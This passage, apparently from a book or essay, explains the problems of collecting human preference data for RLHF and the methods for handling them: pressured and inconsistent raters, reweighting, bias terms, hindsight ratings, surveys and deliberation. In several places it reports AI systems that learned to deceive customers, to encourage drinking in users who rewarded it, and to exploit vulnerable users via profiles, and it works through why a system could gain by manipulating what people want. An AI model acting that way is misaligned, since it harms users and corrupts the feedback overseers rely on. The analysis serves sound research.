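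On average, people departed from their own more frequent answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Over six showings, someone tossing a coin would do so about 34% of the time, so these people were not just guessing. They changed their answers least when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and slightly more often on comparisons they spent longer on. A developer who discarded unstable answers would therefore lose many of those that people had thought hardest about.

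Nearly half of the participants answered the repeated comparisons fairly consistently but relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, and their choices do not show why. A participant who weighs all eight features in the first session and only two in the last may have got tired, in which case her early choices are better evidence of what she thinks. Or she may have worked out what matters to her, in which case her later choices are better evidence. Keswani and colleagues point out that both explanations fit the same record, and that more choices would not distinguish between them without information about people's reasons.

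If someone chooses the first patient over the second 80% of the time, a Bradley–Terry model can represent this by giving the first patient a moderately higher score. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is reasonable when she is weighing real considerations. But the model would assign the same score if she had chosen the second patient throughout the first of five sessions, then changed her mind for good and chosen the first patient in the other four.

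### When training annotators becomes steering them

Researchers can also change people's answers on purpose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people the scoring rules of a simple driving game and asked them to compare pairs of short routes. The researchers tried to get people to judge a route either by the points it earned along the way or by the quality of its decisions, the two standards Knox and colleagues had compared.

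In one experiment, about 40 people per group saw each route's score on a given standard. Their choices moved towards that standard, though nobody told them to use it. Training people to apply a standard also moved their choices towards it, with ten people per group. Changing only the question had a weaker effect. When nine people answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?", their choices shifted modestly towards points. Asking which path showed better decision-making made no statistically significant difference in that game.

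The researchers say they changed how people expressed their preferences, not what they wanted. That is plausible in a game, where everyone has learned the same scoring rules and the researchers can check what a reward model learns against them. The learned reward functions also mostly improved after the intervention, though in one case training people to count points made the result worse. There is no known score to check against when people choose between flattering and frank answers to a business plan. If training changes which answer they choose, the developer cannot tell from the choices whether the training helped them express a preference or gave them a different one.

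Raters also choose according to what they think the system can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better only if the car will drive it well. In the paper's experiment, people compared fast and cautious driving. One group first watched a video of the car driving safely, another watched a video of it crashing, and a third saw no video. The final analysis included 46 people in each group. Those who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than those who had seen safe driving. The effect was small, neither video group differed significantly from the group that saw no video, and the researchers counted only answers that people gave with extreme confidence.

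Showing raters such a video can improve the data if the video is accurate. In a simulation where half of the system's moves were random, feedback from a rater who knew this led to better results than feedback from one who expected perfect driving. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters a representative sample of the system's behaviour, and they consider it manipulation to hide the system's failures in order to get particular ratings.

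A similar distinction applies to instructions. Asking contractors which answer would best help someone decide whether to invest in a business plan gives them a criterion but leaves the judgment to them. If they are told that encouraging answers are better, their choices show mainly that they followed the rule. A developer may have good reasons for such a rule, for example to make raters reject abusive replies, but should present it as company policy and not as something people turned out to prefer. If the developer keeps a comparison group without the rule, others can see how much the rule affected the result.

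Raters may themselves try to influence how an AI behaves. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who believed they were training an AI sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the norms they thought it should follow. Someone who enjoys a sarcastic reply might rate it lower because she doesn't want a chatbot to be sarcastic with children. Her rating is evidence of what she would endorse rather than what she enjoys.

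### Pay and the risk of rejection

Paid raters have another reason to choose an answer they don't prefer. On some crowdsourcing platforms, a client can reject a worker's answers. The worker then loses the fee, and the rejection damages a record that future clients may check. A rater who is unsure may therefore choose whatever she expects the client to accept.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend letting people answer "unsure" without penalty and not paying them in ways that punish careful work, but they do not measure the effect of either. Keswani and colleagues paid everyone $12 an hour, and neither they nor the researchers who changed raters' instructions and beliefs tested what happens when people risk losing their pay. The size of the effect on preference data is therefore uncertain, but the incentive is clear enough in some cases. If a company pays a bonus for agreeing with other raters,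 someone who prefers the frank answer but expects most people to choose flattery has a reason to choose flattery too. A developer could guarantee payment for a random batch of comparisons, tell the raters, and see whether their choices change.

### Steady answers and second thoughts

Repeating questions is a cheap way to find people who have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. But the method works only because people without preferences tend to answer erratically. Fear, compulsion and low expectations can produce very steady answers, so repeating questions may not reveal their influence. A rater who chooses flattery to earn a bonus, for example, would probably choose it again next week.

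| Person | Answer when asked again | Effect of removing inconsistent answers |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor with no opinion about a greeting | Often different | Rightly removes her scores |
| Omar, who gambles every Friday despite trying to stop | The same | Keeps his refusals |
| Priya, who has a phobia of crowds | The same | Keeps her refusals |
| Employees whose manager can see their answers | The same | Keeps their approval |
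| Someone who has only ever used a clumsy chatbot | The same, until a better one appears | Keeps the high rating |
| Leo, who accepts invitations and panics at the door | Different | Removes his acceptances, which show what he wants |
| A rater who has thought again | Different | Removes her better judgment |

If a developer gives more weight to people who answer consistently, those whose choices are most compulsive or fearful may gain influence over the trained system. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent rating is not necessarily valid, but they are mainly concerned with people who interpret a question differently. For example, one rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Interviewing raters about what they think a question means can reveal these differences, but it would not reveal that the 95 employees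 who approved of their scheduling system were afraid of their manager, because they understood the question.

Asking again under different circumstances would help more than repeating the same question. The employees might change their answers if the second survey were anonymous, and Nora might rate her chatbot differently at breakfast. But Priya would probably decline at any hour, and a person who has adapted to poor options may not change her mind until she has better ones.

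Discarding changed answers can also distort the result. Suppose 100 people compare the flattering and frank answers about a business plan twice, a week apart. Forty choose the flattering answer both times, and 40 choose the frank one both times. The other 20 switch from the flattering answer to the frank one after noticing that the flattering answer ignored a flaw in the plan. The frank answer wins the second round 60 to 40, but if the developer removes everyone who switched, the result is a tie.

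Raters with no opinion should switch in both directions about equally often, so a developer could take 20 switches in the same direction as a sign that the raters were not just guessing. Fatigue could also produce that pattern, for example if tired raters favoured the shorter answer and the frank one was shorter. But raters who switched because of the flaw can probably say what it was.

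## Excluding, reweighting or modelling suspect choices

Suppose a company picks 60 of its 100 raters at random and guarantees their payment. It then asks all 100 to compare a flattering answer, A, with a frank answer, B, to the question about the business plan. Of the 60 with guaranteed payment, 34 choose A. The other 40 could lose their fee and suspect that the client likes encouraging answers, and 36 of them choose A. In total, 70 of the 100 raters choose A.

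The 40 choices are suspect because the raters' circumstances give reason to doubt that these choices show what the raters want. The company can exclude them, give them less weight, or keep them and model the effect of the threat.

### One dataset, four score gaps

Developers fit a reward model by minimising a "loss", which is large when the scores make people's actual choices improbable. To make some choices count for less, they can multiply each person's contribution to the loss by a weight, w:

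loss = −Σ wᵢ ln P(the answer person i chose over the one they rejected)

Ordinary training gives every choice a weight of 1. A weight of 0 excludes a choice, and 0.5 makes it count half as much. The company may not know who felt threatened, so the table includes a detector that catches 80% of the pressured choices and wrongly drops 10% of the free ones. The last column shows the odds that the finished system gives answer A, assuming it started from even odds and training reached the exact optimum with a penalty weight of 0.1.

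| Treatment | Choices for A and B after weighting | Score gap | Odds of A after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every choice equally | 70 and 30 | 0.85 | About 4,800 to 1 |
| Give pressured choices half weight | 52 and 28 | 0.62 | About 490 to 1 |
| Exclude what the detector flags | 37.8 and 24.2 | 0.45 | About 86 to 1 |
| Exclude all pressured choices | 34 and 26 | 0.27 | About 15 to 1 |

Even the imperfect detector removes more than two thirds of the distortion. Giving suspect choices half weight removes less, no matter how much data of the same kind the company collects.

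Excluding the pressured choices also makes the estimate less precise. With only 60 choices left, the margin of error on the gap of 0.27 is about 0.5 either way, so the company can't be confident that raters prefer the flattering answer at all. Keeping the pressured choices at half weight would narrow the margin only to a little over 0.4, while moving the estimate by 0.35 in a direction the company knows to be wrong. The small gain in precision doesn't justify the added bias here, but half weighting would be easier to justify if there were very few free choices or if the threat had only a slight effect.

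### Adding a term for the pressure

Instead of discarding the 40 choices, the company can add a bias term, b, to the Bradley–Terry formula to represent the threat's push towards A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB + b)))

For raters with guaranteed pay, b is 0, so their choices give the gap directly, as 0.27. The pressured choices give ln(36/4), or 2.20, for the gap plus the bias, so b is 2.20 − 0.27 = 1.93.

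For this pair of answers, the extra term gives the company 0.27, the same result as excluding the pressured choices, because the free choices determine the gap and the pressured ones are used only to measure the bias.

Modelling becomes useful when the company has a second pair of answers but no free choices between them. Suppose the question is about a novel, every rater could lose their fee, and 80% choose the flattering answer. Excluding the threatened choices would leave no data on this pair. Without correction, the gap in favour of the flattering answer is ln(80/20), or 1.39. If the threat biased raters as much as it did with the business plan, by 1.93, the corrected gap is 1.39 − 1.93, or −0.54, and the frank answer scores higher, but if the bias was only 1.0, the gap is +0.39 and the flattering answer does. Both assumptions fit the choices perfectly, so the company's guess about the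 bias decides which answer the system learns to prefer.

The company can make the guess less arbitrary by paying people to choose freely on some other questions. If the bias is close to 1.93 for business plans, poems and cover letters, the company can reasonably assume a similar figure for novels. If it varies between 1 and 2, nobody knows which answer about the novel people prefer.

A bias term changes the predicted choice only if it affects the options differently. The Stanford course Machine Learning from Human Preferences suggests modelling tired conference reviewers by lowering an option's score as their workload grows. That makes sense for predicting whether a reviewer will agree to review another paper. But when a reviewer compares two papers, both scores fall by the same amount, so the term cancels out.

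Sometimes there are no free choices on any question. Guaranteed pay, for instance, doesn't remove the pleasure of praise. If praise sways half of the people who would otherwise choose frankness, 70 choices for flattery reflect only 40 on the merits, as in the original example. If it sways a fifth of them, the figure is 62 or 63. To estimate the share swayed, the company needs some other comparison. For example, it could ask people to choose between answers about a stranger's plan, where the praise isn't for them.

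### Screening on circumstances

Suppose a developer drops ten of the 60 free choices, all for A, because they think flattery is bad for people. That leaves 24 for A and 26 for B, so the gap falls to −0.08 and B, the frank answer, ranks first. A developer who liked flattery could instead drop ten choices for B and raise the gap to 0.75. Anyone who discards choices because of which option people picked can produce any ranking they like, and the result will look like the raters' preference.

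A developer should therefore decide whether to keep a choice based on the circumstances in which it was made, not on which option the person picked. Excluding the pressured raters removes 36 choices for A and only four for B, but the company would have excluded the same people if they had all chosen B. Bernheim and Rangel's demand for evidence of error from outside the choices has a similar purpose. The circumstances can include what was on the screen, so a detector may use the fact that one answer was flattering, but not the fact that the rater chose it.

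Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, built a method that respects this rule. They assume that a rater first forms a true preference and that something, such as a distraction, may then reverse the recorded choice. If p is the probability that the rater truly prefers an answer and ε is the chance of a reversal, the probability of recording a choice for that answer is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

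Their method estimates ε separately for each comparison, using the lengths of the two answers, how predictable they are to the language model, and how far apart the model scores them. They designed these measures to stay the same if the chosen and rejected answers swap places. For example, the method uses the average length of the two answers and the size of the difference in their lengths, but not whether the rater picked the longer one.

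This formula suits distracted raters better than frightened ones. About 57% of the free raters chose A. Because the formula reverses choices for A and B at the same rate, it gives a recorded share for A between 43% and 57%, whatever the value of ε. It therefore can't explain why 90% of the pressured raters chose A, which would require a model with a bias toward A.

Many developers instead screen people for unusual patterns in their answers. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three common ways of doing this on two datasets in which other checks had already identified the spammers, who click through without doing the task. In one dataset, 123 people had judged 350 items for safety, and in the other, 207 crowdworkers had answered questions about their working lives. When the methods removed more than about 5% of people, the average answers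 moved further from those of the genuine participants.

Fleisig and colleagues found that methods for detecting spammers often removed people who simply disagreed with the others. Most spammers gave answers similar to everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time, but the methods were better at detecting random clicking. The findings come from only two datasets, as none of the others among the 22 considered met the researchers' requirements, partly because spammers' responses are rarely kept. The findings support using evidence such as attention checks or time spent on a task, which doesn't depend on whether someone holds an unpopular view.

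### What weighting has achieved so far

Several recent methods estimate the weights from the choices themselves. Most build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on people's comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used comparisons that several people had judged. Their method assumes that each comparison has a true answer, estimates how often each rater gets it right, and gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree. The weight never falls below a half, even when reliable raters split evenly. The method also discards comparisons it classifies as ties. In one dataset, it classified 29% of comparisons as ties, up from 12% under simple voting.

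With DPO and an eight-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. A much simpler filter, which removed the comparisons raters felt least confident about, raised it to 45.2%, about half the gain. Results for a second model were mixed, with the Arena-Hard score falling slightly on the same data. Some reliability scores were low only because the person had judged very few comparisons.

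Giving more weight to raters who agree with the majority would make things worse for the business plan, because people who share the same fear agree with one another and so look reliable. In that dataset, 90% of the pressured raters agree with the majority, compared with 57% of the free ones. If the company weighted each group by its rate of agreement, a cruder rule than the one Huang and colleagues used, the gap would rise from 0.85 to 1.04.

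Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each comparison its own weight, which stays at 1 unless the partly trained model clearly favours the other option. This breaks the rule about circumstances, since a choice becomes suspect only because of the option the person picked. The weighting is easier to justify when the errors are random. To test the method, they reversed 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in about 20,000 comparisons and trained a small language model on them. Another AI model then judged the small model's answers against those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unaltered labels.

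| Labels reversed | Win rate of ordinary DPO | Win rate with reliability weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 55.1% |

The method's success did not come mainly from finding the reversed labels. It flagged only 30% or 31% of them, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. A rival method that spread its corrections evenly over reversed and correct labels did equally well, averaging 54.0% against 54.1%. Both beat ordinary DPO even when no labels had been reversed, so some of the benefit probably comes from making training more cautious in general. If the company had a detector of pressured choices with the same error rates, excluding the choices it flagged would lower the gap for the business plan only from 0.85 to about 0.76.

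Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on any such method when each comparison has only one choice. Even if the true gap is known to be d, and a choice is known to be as likely to have been reversed as not, the best rule for detecting a reversal will be wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(|d|)). For the gap of 0.27, that is 43%, barely better than a coin toss. Reversals are detectable only when the right answer is obvious, which is where a developer has less need of people's preferences.

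Systematic errors are even harder to handle. In simulations, Luo and colleagues tied some of the reversals to a feature unrelated to the true preferences, which biased the estimate in one direction. Their method reduced the error in the estimated preferences from 0.67 to 0.53, but training on the correct labels would have reduced it to 0.17. Pressure, flattery and manipulation all produce systematic errors, so methods that work on random errors may do little to correct them.

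### Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

The figure of 0.27 depends on the assumption that the raters with guaranteed pay are the ones who show their preferences. People may instead concentrate only when their money is at risk, in which case the pressured raters reveal the true gap of 2.20 and carelessness gives the others a bias of −1.93. This explanation fits all 100 choices equally well.

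Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't rule out any claim about what a person wants, even if an observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. They divide a person into a reward function, which scores how much the person wants each outcome, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the actions, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

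Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and find that this measure favours absurd explanations. Omar, for example, gambles on Fridays while trying to give it up. One very simple explanation is that he wants nothing and just happens to behave as he does. Another is that he wants to do exactly what he does at every moment and always succeeds, and a third is that he wants to avoid everything he does and always fails.

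Each of these programs needs only a description of Omar's behaviour and a line or two of code. The sensible explanation is that he would rather see his friends but has a craving he struggles to control. A program for this explanation is longer because it also has to specify what counts as a craving and how strong it is in each situation. Another explanation is that Omar wants the opposite of everything we think he wants and systematically works against his own wishes. This predicts the same behaviour and is about as simple as the sensible explanation.

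The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that any sensible explanation must be more complex than the absurd ones. The mirror image is the bigger problem anyway, because a rule that cannot distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite is useless for training.

They conclude that developers must add "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting rationally. They do not regard this as hopeless, because people often agree about when someone is being irrational and so must already share assumptions of this kind. In the business-plan case, the assumption is that a threat to someone's pay gives her a reason to choose A that has nothing to do with how good A is. Few people would dispute that, but developers could not have learned it from the choices alone.

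Evidence about how people reach their decisions can help too. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her cards are excellent, but he is betting so confidently that he may have better ones, and she stays in. If she wants money, she must think she is ahead. If she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by losing, she must think he is ahead. Her action is the same in both cases, but we could tell them apart if we knew whether she had based her decision on the odds or on Bob's manner. Asking raters why they chose an answer is worthwhile for the same reason.

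### When a system has overridden a preference

Armstrong and Mindermann also apply their framework to systems that influence the people they learn from. Suppose a shopping site shows a customer a manipulative advertisement, he buys the product, and the site records that he likes it. His purchase could mean that the advertisement changed what he wants and he then acted sensibly, or that he still wants what he always did and the advertisement made him act against it.

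By their definition, a system overrides someone's preferences when it puts him in a situation where his actions serve those preferences badly. To apply this, a developer first has to determine what the customer wanted, perhaps from what he buys when nobody is advertising to him. If his usual purchases are worth 10 to him by that standard and those he makes after seeing the advertisement are worth 4, the loss of 6 is a sign of overriding. An informative advertisement would not count as overriding, because it would lead him to purchases worth at least as much to him as his usual ones.

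The definition gives no rule for whose standard to use when a person's preferences have changed for good reasons, as the piano pupil's did. It also has no natural starting point. If the customer already makes mistakes, a system counts as overriding his preferences merely because it fails to make him perfectly rational, which can't be right. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet capture ideas such as self-determination.

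They also show why treating manipulated preferences as improbable is not enough to protect people. Suppose the customer would get a total value of 10 if the system left him alone. It could instead manipulate him into wanting something trivially easy to supply. If the new want were genuine, supplying it would be worth 1,000, and if his old preferences still applied, the result would be worth 5. A system that gives the new want only a 1% chance of being genuine calculates

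0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 5 = 14.95

and this is more than 10, so manipulating him maximises the expected value. In Bob's case, the system took the converted Bob's scores at face value. Here it almost entirely discounts them and the incentive remains, because the system can choose which new want to create. A developer would have to forbid the system to count satisfaction it produced in this way, instead of just giving it a low weight.

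### Inferring temptation and false beliefs

Given enough assumptions, a program can draw subtle conclusions from behaviour. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) assume that a person may have false beliefs and may be tempted by immediate rewards. They represent temptation by dividing a reward's value by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures the person's impatience. If k is 1 and the delay is in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55. Thirty days before the first payment, the two are worth about 3.23 and 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum but takes the $100 when the day comes.

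In one example, a man walks through a simulated town to get lunch three times, eating at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian cafe once. A program that treats mistakes as random noise infers that he prefers doughnuts. A program that allows for temptation estimates a 59% probability that he prefers the cafe.

The important evidence is his route to the cafe, which was longer than necessary and avoided passing close to a doughnut shop. A person who preferred doughnuts would have no reason to make that detour, but someone who preferred the cafe and expected to be tempted would. Real people's choices can provide similar evidence. If Omar walks home the long way to avoid a betting shop, that one walk may show more about what he wants than several evenings of gambling.

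Evans and colleagues compared the program's conclusion with the judgments of 50 people who saw the same three walks. Of these people, 54% (±7 percentage points) thought the walker preferred the cafe, so they were almost evenly divided. A single walk was even harder to interpret. The detour could also mean that the walker was heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed, and when people did not know what the walker believed, explanations like this did better than temptation. The program represents this ambiguity by assigning each explanation a probability instead of settling on one.

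The experiment tests whether the program's inferences match people's. It can't test whether either are correct, because the walker was fictional and had no real preferences. The program reaches a conclusion only because its designers specified which mistakes people make, so it would never infer that the walker might be afraid of someone who works at the cafe.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, focus on false beliefs. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach treasure on a grid. One clip ends with the robot at the left edge, and a longer one takes it closer to the treasure. The person will choose the first clip if she wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, beside the treasure. A program that assumes she understands the grid will infer that she likes the left edge for its own sake.

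They avoid this by giving each clip two kinds of value:

score of a clip = rewards during the clip + what the person expects to follow from where it ends

If the person liked the left edge itself, she would favour clips in which the robot passes through it and carries on, whereas if she only believes it is a shortcut, she will favour clips that end there. Given enough comparisons, the program can separate her goal from her mistaken belief, even if nobody has specified the mistake in advance.

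Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two conditions. First, a reward function must be able to express what the person wants. Second, the person must judge each clip by imagining what would happen after it ends, using one consistent picture of the world in which early events have no permanent effect. Armstrong and Mindermann say that assumptions of this kind are unavoidable.

The method could in principle help with a rater who wants her business to succeed and chooses the flattering answer because she wrongly believes that it is accurate and will help. But to separate her goal from her belief, a developer would need comparisons in which the more flattering option is not the more successful one, such as complete accounts of what happened after people followed each answer. Ordinary preference data don't record what happened afterwards. The method also cannot help with the pressured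 raters, who know exactly how good the answers are and choose A anyway.

### Whose needs go unlearned

Excluding the 40 pressured raters gave a sensible answer because the company had chosen at random whose pay to guarantee. Threats rarely affect raters at random. New raters may feel them more, since a rejection hurts a short record more than a long one.

Suppose that 40 of the 100 raters are new, but only ten of the 60 free choices come from them. Eight of those ten are for A, compared with 26 of the 50 from experienced raters. Excluding the pressured choices leaves new raters with a sixth of the influence, although they make up 40% of the workforce. If the company instead counts each group in proportion to its size, the share for A is

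0.6 × 0.52 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.632

and the gap is 0.54, twice the figure that simple exclusion gives. This correction depends heavily on ten people, so the company would do better to guarantee more new raters' pay and ask them again.

The loss is more serious when a developer excludes people because they seem vulnerable. Suppose 20 of a chatbot's 100 users have memory problems, and the developer removes all their ratings because their judgment might be unreliable. The chatbot can give either a brief answer or a slower one that repeats the main point. Fifty of the other 80 users choose the brief answer, while 18 of the 20 choose the slower one. With everyone included, the brief answer wins by 52 to 48, a log-odds gap of 0.08. Without the 20, it wins by 50 to 30, and the gap is 0.51. The system will favour brief answers much more strongly, and nothing in its training data will show that most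 of the excluded users needed the slower one.

There can be good reasons to leave out some of these people's choices. In the experiments with simulated users, a model learned to encourage drinking in the few users who rewarded it for doing so. But a developer can exclude particular choices without discarding everything a person chose. If a user rates a conversation highly because it encouraged her to drink during a crisis, the developer can set aside her ratings from the crisis and keep those from ordinary days, including her ratings of how clearly the chatbot explains things. The developer should also be careful about storing a label such as "vulnerable" where the system can use it, since the model in those experiments used user profiles to identify users it could exploit.

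Once a system serves a group badly, the problem can grow. Machine Learning from Human Preferences points out that if the conference-reviewing assistant learns mainly from senior reviewers, junior reviewers will find it less useful and stop using it, so it will collect even less data from them. In the course's simple model, a 10% advantage becomes 40% after 15 rounds. These figures are illustrative and assume that quality rises more than proportionally with the amount of data. To prevent this, the course recommends reporting quality for each group separately and collecting a minimum amount of data from every group, which costs more than asking whoever is easiest to reach.

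A developer who keeps everyone's choices must still decide how to combine them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the method's statistical problems, discusses whether a reward model should represent the preferences of the average person, a subgroup or each individual, and when sparse and conflicting comparisons can reveal any of these. If the chatbot's developer chooses the average, the brief answer wins narrowly and 18 of the 20 users with memory problems get the answer they did not choose. Separate scores would serve both groups better. The developer would not need to diagnose anyone to use them, because the chatbot can offer a setting for slower answers that people turn on themselves.

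## Asking for judgments that people stand by on reflection

When users can turn on a setting for slower answers, the developer doesn't have to guess what their ratings mean, because the setting lets the developer ask a better question at a better time. Developers who doubt the choices in their data can often do something similar. They can collect judgments that people are more likely to stand by later, instead of repairing the choices they already have. The methods differ in what developers ask, when they ask it and who answers, as the table shows for Nora's chatbot.

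| Method | Question | When | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating in hindsight | Was last night's conversation worth it? | The next day, or after seeing a simulated outcome | Nora, or a rater standing in for her |
| Survey | Do you want more messages like this one? | Outside the conversation | Nora |
| Advance setting | Should the chatbot wind down at eleven? | At six in the evening | Nora |
| Deliberation | How should companion chatbots treat people who stay up late? | After hearing evidence and arguments | A group of users or members of the public |

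### Rating advice once the outcome is known

Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the adviser may have influenced her prediction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose letting people see the outcome before they rate the advice.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer has it. On the scale that Liang and colleagues use, buying the cheapest suitable product scores 1, buying nothing scores 0, and buying an unsuitable one scores −1. If a shopping chatbot tells the truth, she buys nothing and scores 0. If it claims that one of the televisions is 8K, and she is 90% sure that this is true, she expects a score of

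0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

An immediate rating therefore rewards the lie. Once the television arrives, her score is −1, and honesty wins.

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and it would be wrong to let people come to harm just to get better training data. Liang and colleagues therefore have a language model simulate what the customer does and what happens next, and show the result to whoever gives the rating. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. If a fifth of the simulations wrongly show that the television is 8K, the lie still gets an average rating of −0.6, which is worse than 0. The chatbot can't raise that average by lying more convincingly, because its claims don't affect what the simulation shows about the television.

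Researchers trained small language models as advisers, with a larger model playing both the customer and the judge. When the judge rated conversations immediately, its satisfaction ratings rose during training while the customer's true score fell below zero. The researchers then had 200 people shop with the help of one of two chatbots.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
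|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have judged the two chatbots equally good. People could not tell which chatbot had served them better until they found out what they had bought. Their immediate ratings correlated with their true scores for the hindsight-trained chatbot, but showed no significant correlation for the other. Immediate ratings may therefore be more informative when the system has not learned to distort them.

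The training data came from a simulated judge, so the study doesn't show what would happen if developers trained on real people's hindsight. The researchers also told participants what to look for, so nobody could dispute whether a purchase was a success. Simulating how a business plan turns out would be much harder than checking a television's resolution, and a simulator that overestimated businesses' chances of success would reward flattery.

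Hindsight can be biased too. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. Hindsight also wouldn't help with Bob, who looks back on his conversion to conspiracy theories with approval. Asking people in hindsight works best when the outcome will show them that a belief was false.

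### Asking people what they want to see

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's algorithm showed people with what they said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then judged all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

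The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about that side, by 0.17. Users wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter had found in internal tests that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site. For political content, at least, a developer who measured engagement would have reached a different conclusion from one who asked users what they wanted.

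Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on the survey. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty, breaking ties at random. The tweets in this feed expressed more happiness, less anger, less partisanship and less political hostility than those the algorithm selected.

But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as before. A feed like this could make people more comfortable while reinforcing what they already believe.

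In the Facebook audit described earlier, by contrast, following users' stated interests would have shown them more posts by friends of another race or religion. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side partly out of deliberate preference and not just by reflex. If so, asking people to reflect will not remove that preference, and a developer who objects to it needs a reason other than that users didn't really mean it.

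In a variation, the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards political opponents. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. It seems a reasonable compromise, since it applies the researchers' values only where users had expressed no preference.

These feeds were exploratory simulations that nobody used. The pool of tweets was also small, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of it, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to choose. Answering questions about twenty tweets in a row doesn't require much reflection either, so people might have revised what they told the survey they wanted if they had thought about it for longer.

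### Choosing in advance and deliberating first

An advance setting has one advantage over a survey because people have to live with their answer. Nothing happens if Nora says in a survey that she wants to be asleep by eleven, but if she sets the chatbot to wind down at eleven, it will, so she has a reason to think about whether she means it.

The setting can still be wrong. If she has had terrible news that night, she may have good reason to want to talk until one in the morning. The developer could let her override the setting after a short wait and ask her the next day whether she was glad she did. A person who never changes a setting may not have noticed it, so the developer shouldn't assume she is happy with the default.

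Deliberation gives people information and arguments before they judge. In political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls, a random sample of people answer questions, read a balanced briefing, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then answer the original questions again. This would be far too slow for ranking individual chatbot replies, but it suits deciding general rules, such as whether a companion chatbot may tell users it will miss them.

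People who deliberate about an AI system's rules may want different ones than its developers do. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a study in which members of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed what rules AI should follow. Their rules differed from the developers', partly because of their experience of oppression.

However, even a careful question can influence the answer. As Kanwal and Tran point out, people like a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. Similarly, readers of a briefing on companion chatbots might reach different conclusions depending on whether it begins with loneliness or dependence. A developer can give different groups differently worded briefings and be more confident in a rule that they all support. Kanwal and Tran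 want developers to keep checking whether people endorse the way their preferences are changing, instead of treating one answer as fixed.

### What a fully informed person would want

Each of these methods supplies something the original choice lacked, such as a fact or a calm state of mind. According to ideal-adviser theories in philosophy, what is good for you is what you would want for yourself if you were fully informed and thinking clearly.

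Richard Brandt described such a procedure, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). The person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind, and the desires that survive count as rational. Omar, for example, would picture his losses and his missed evenings with friends whenever he felt like gambling. If the desire faded, it would fail the test. But a craving that the facts did not weaken would pass, even though that is a good reason to distrust it.

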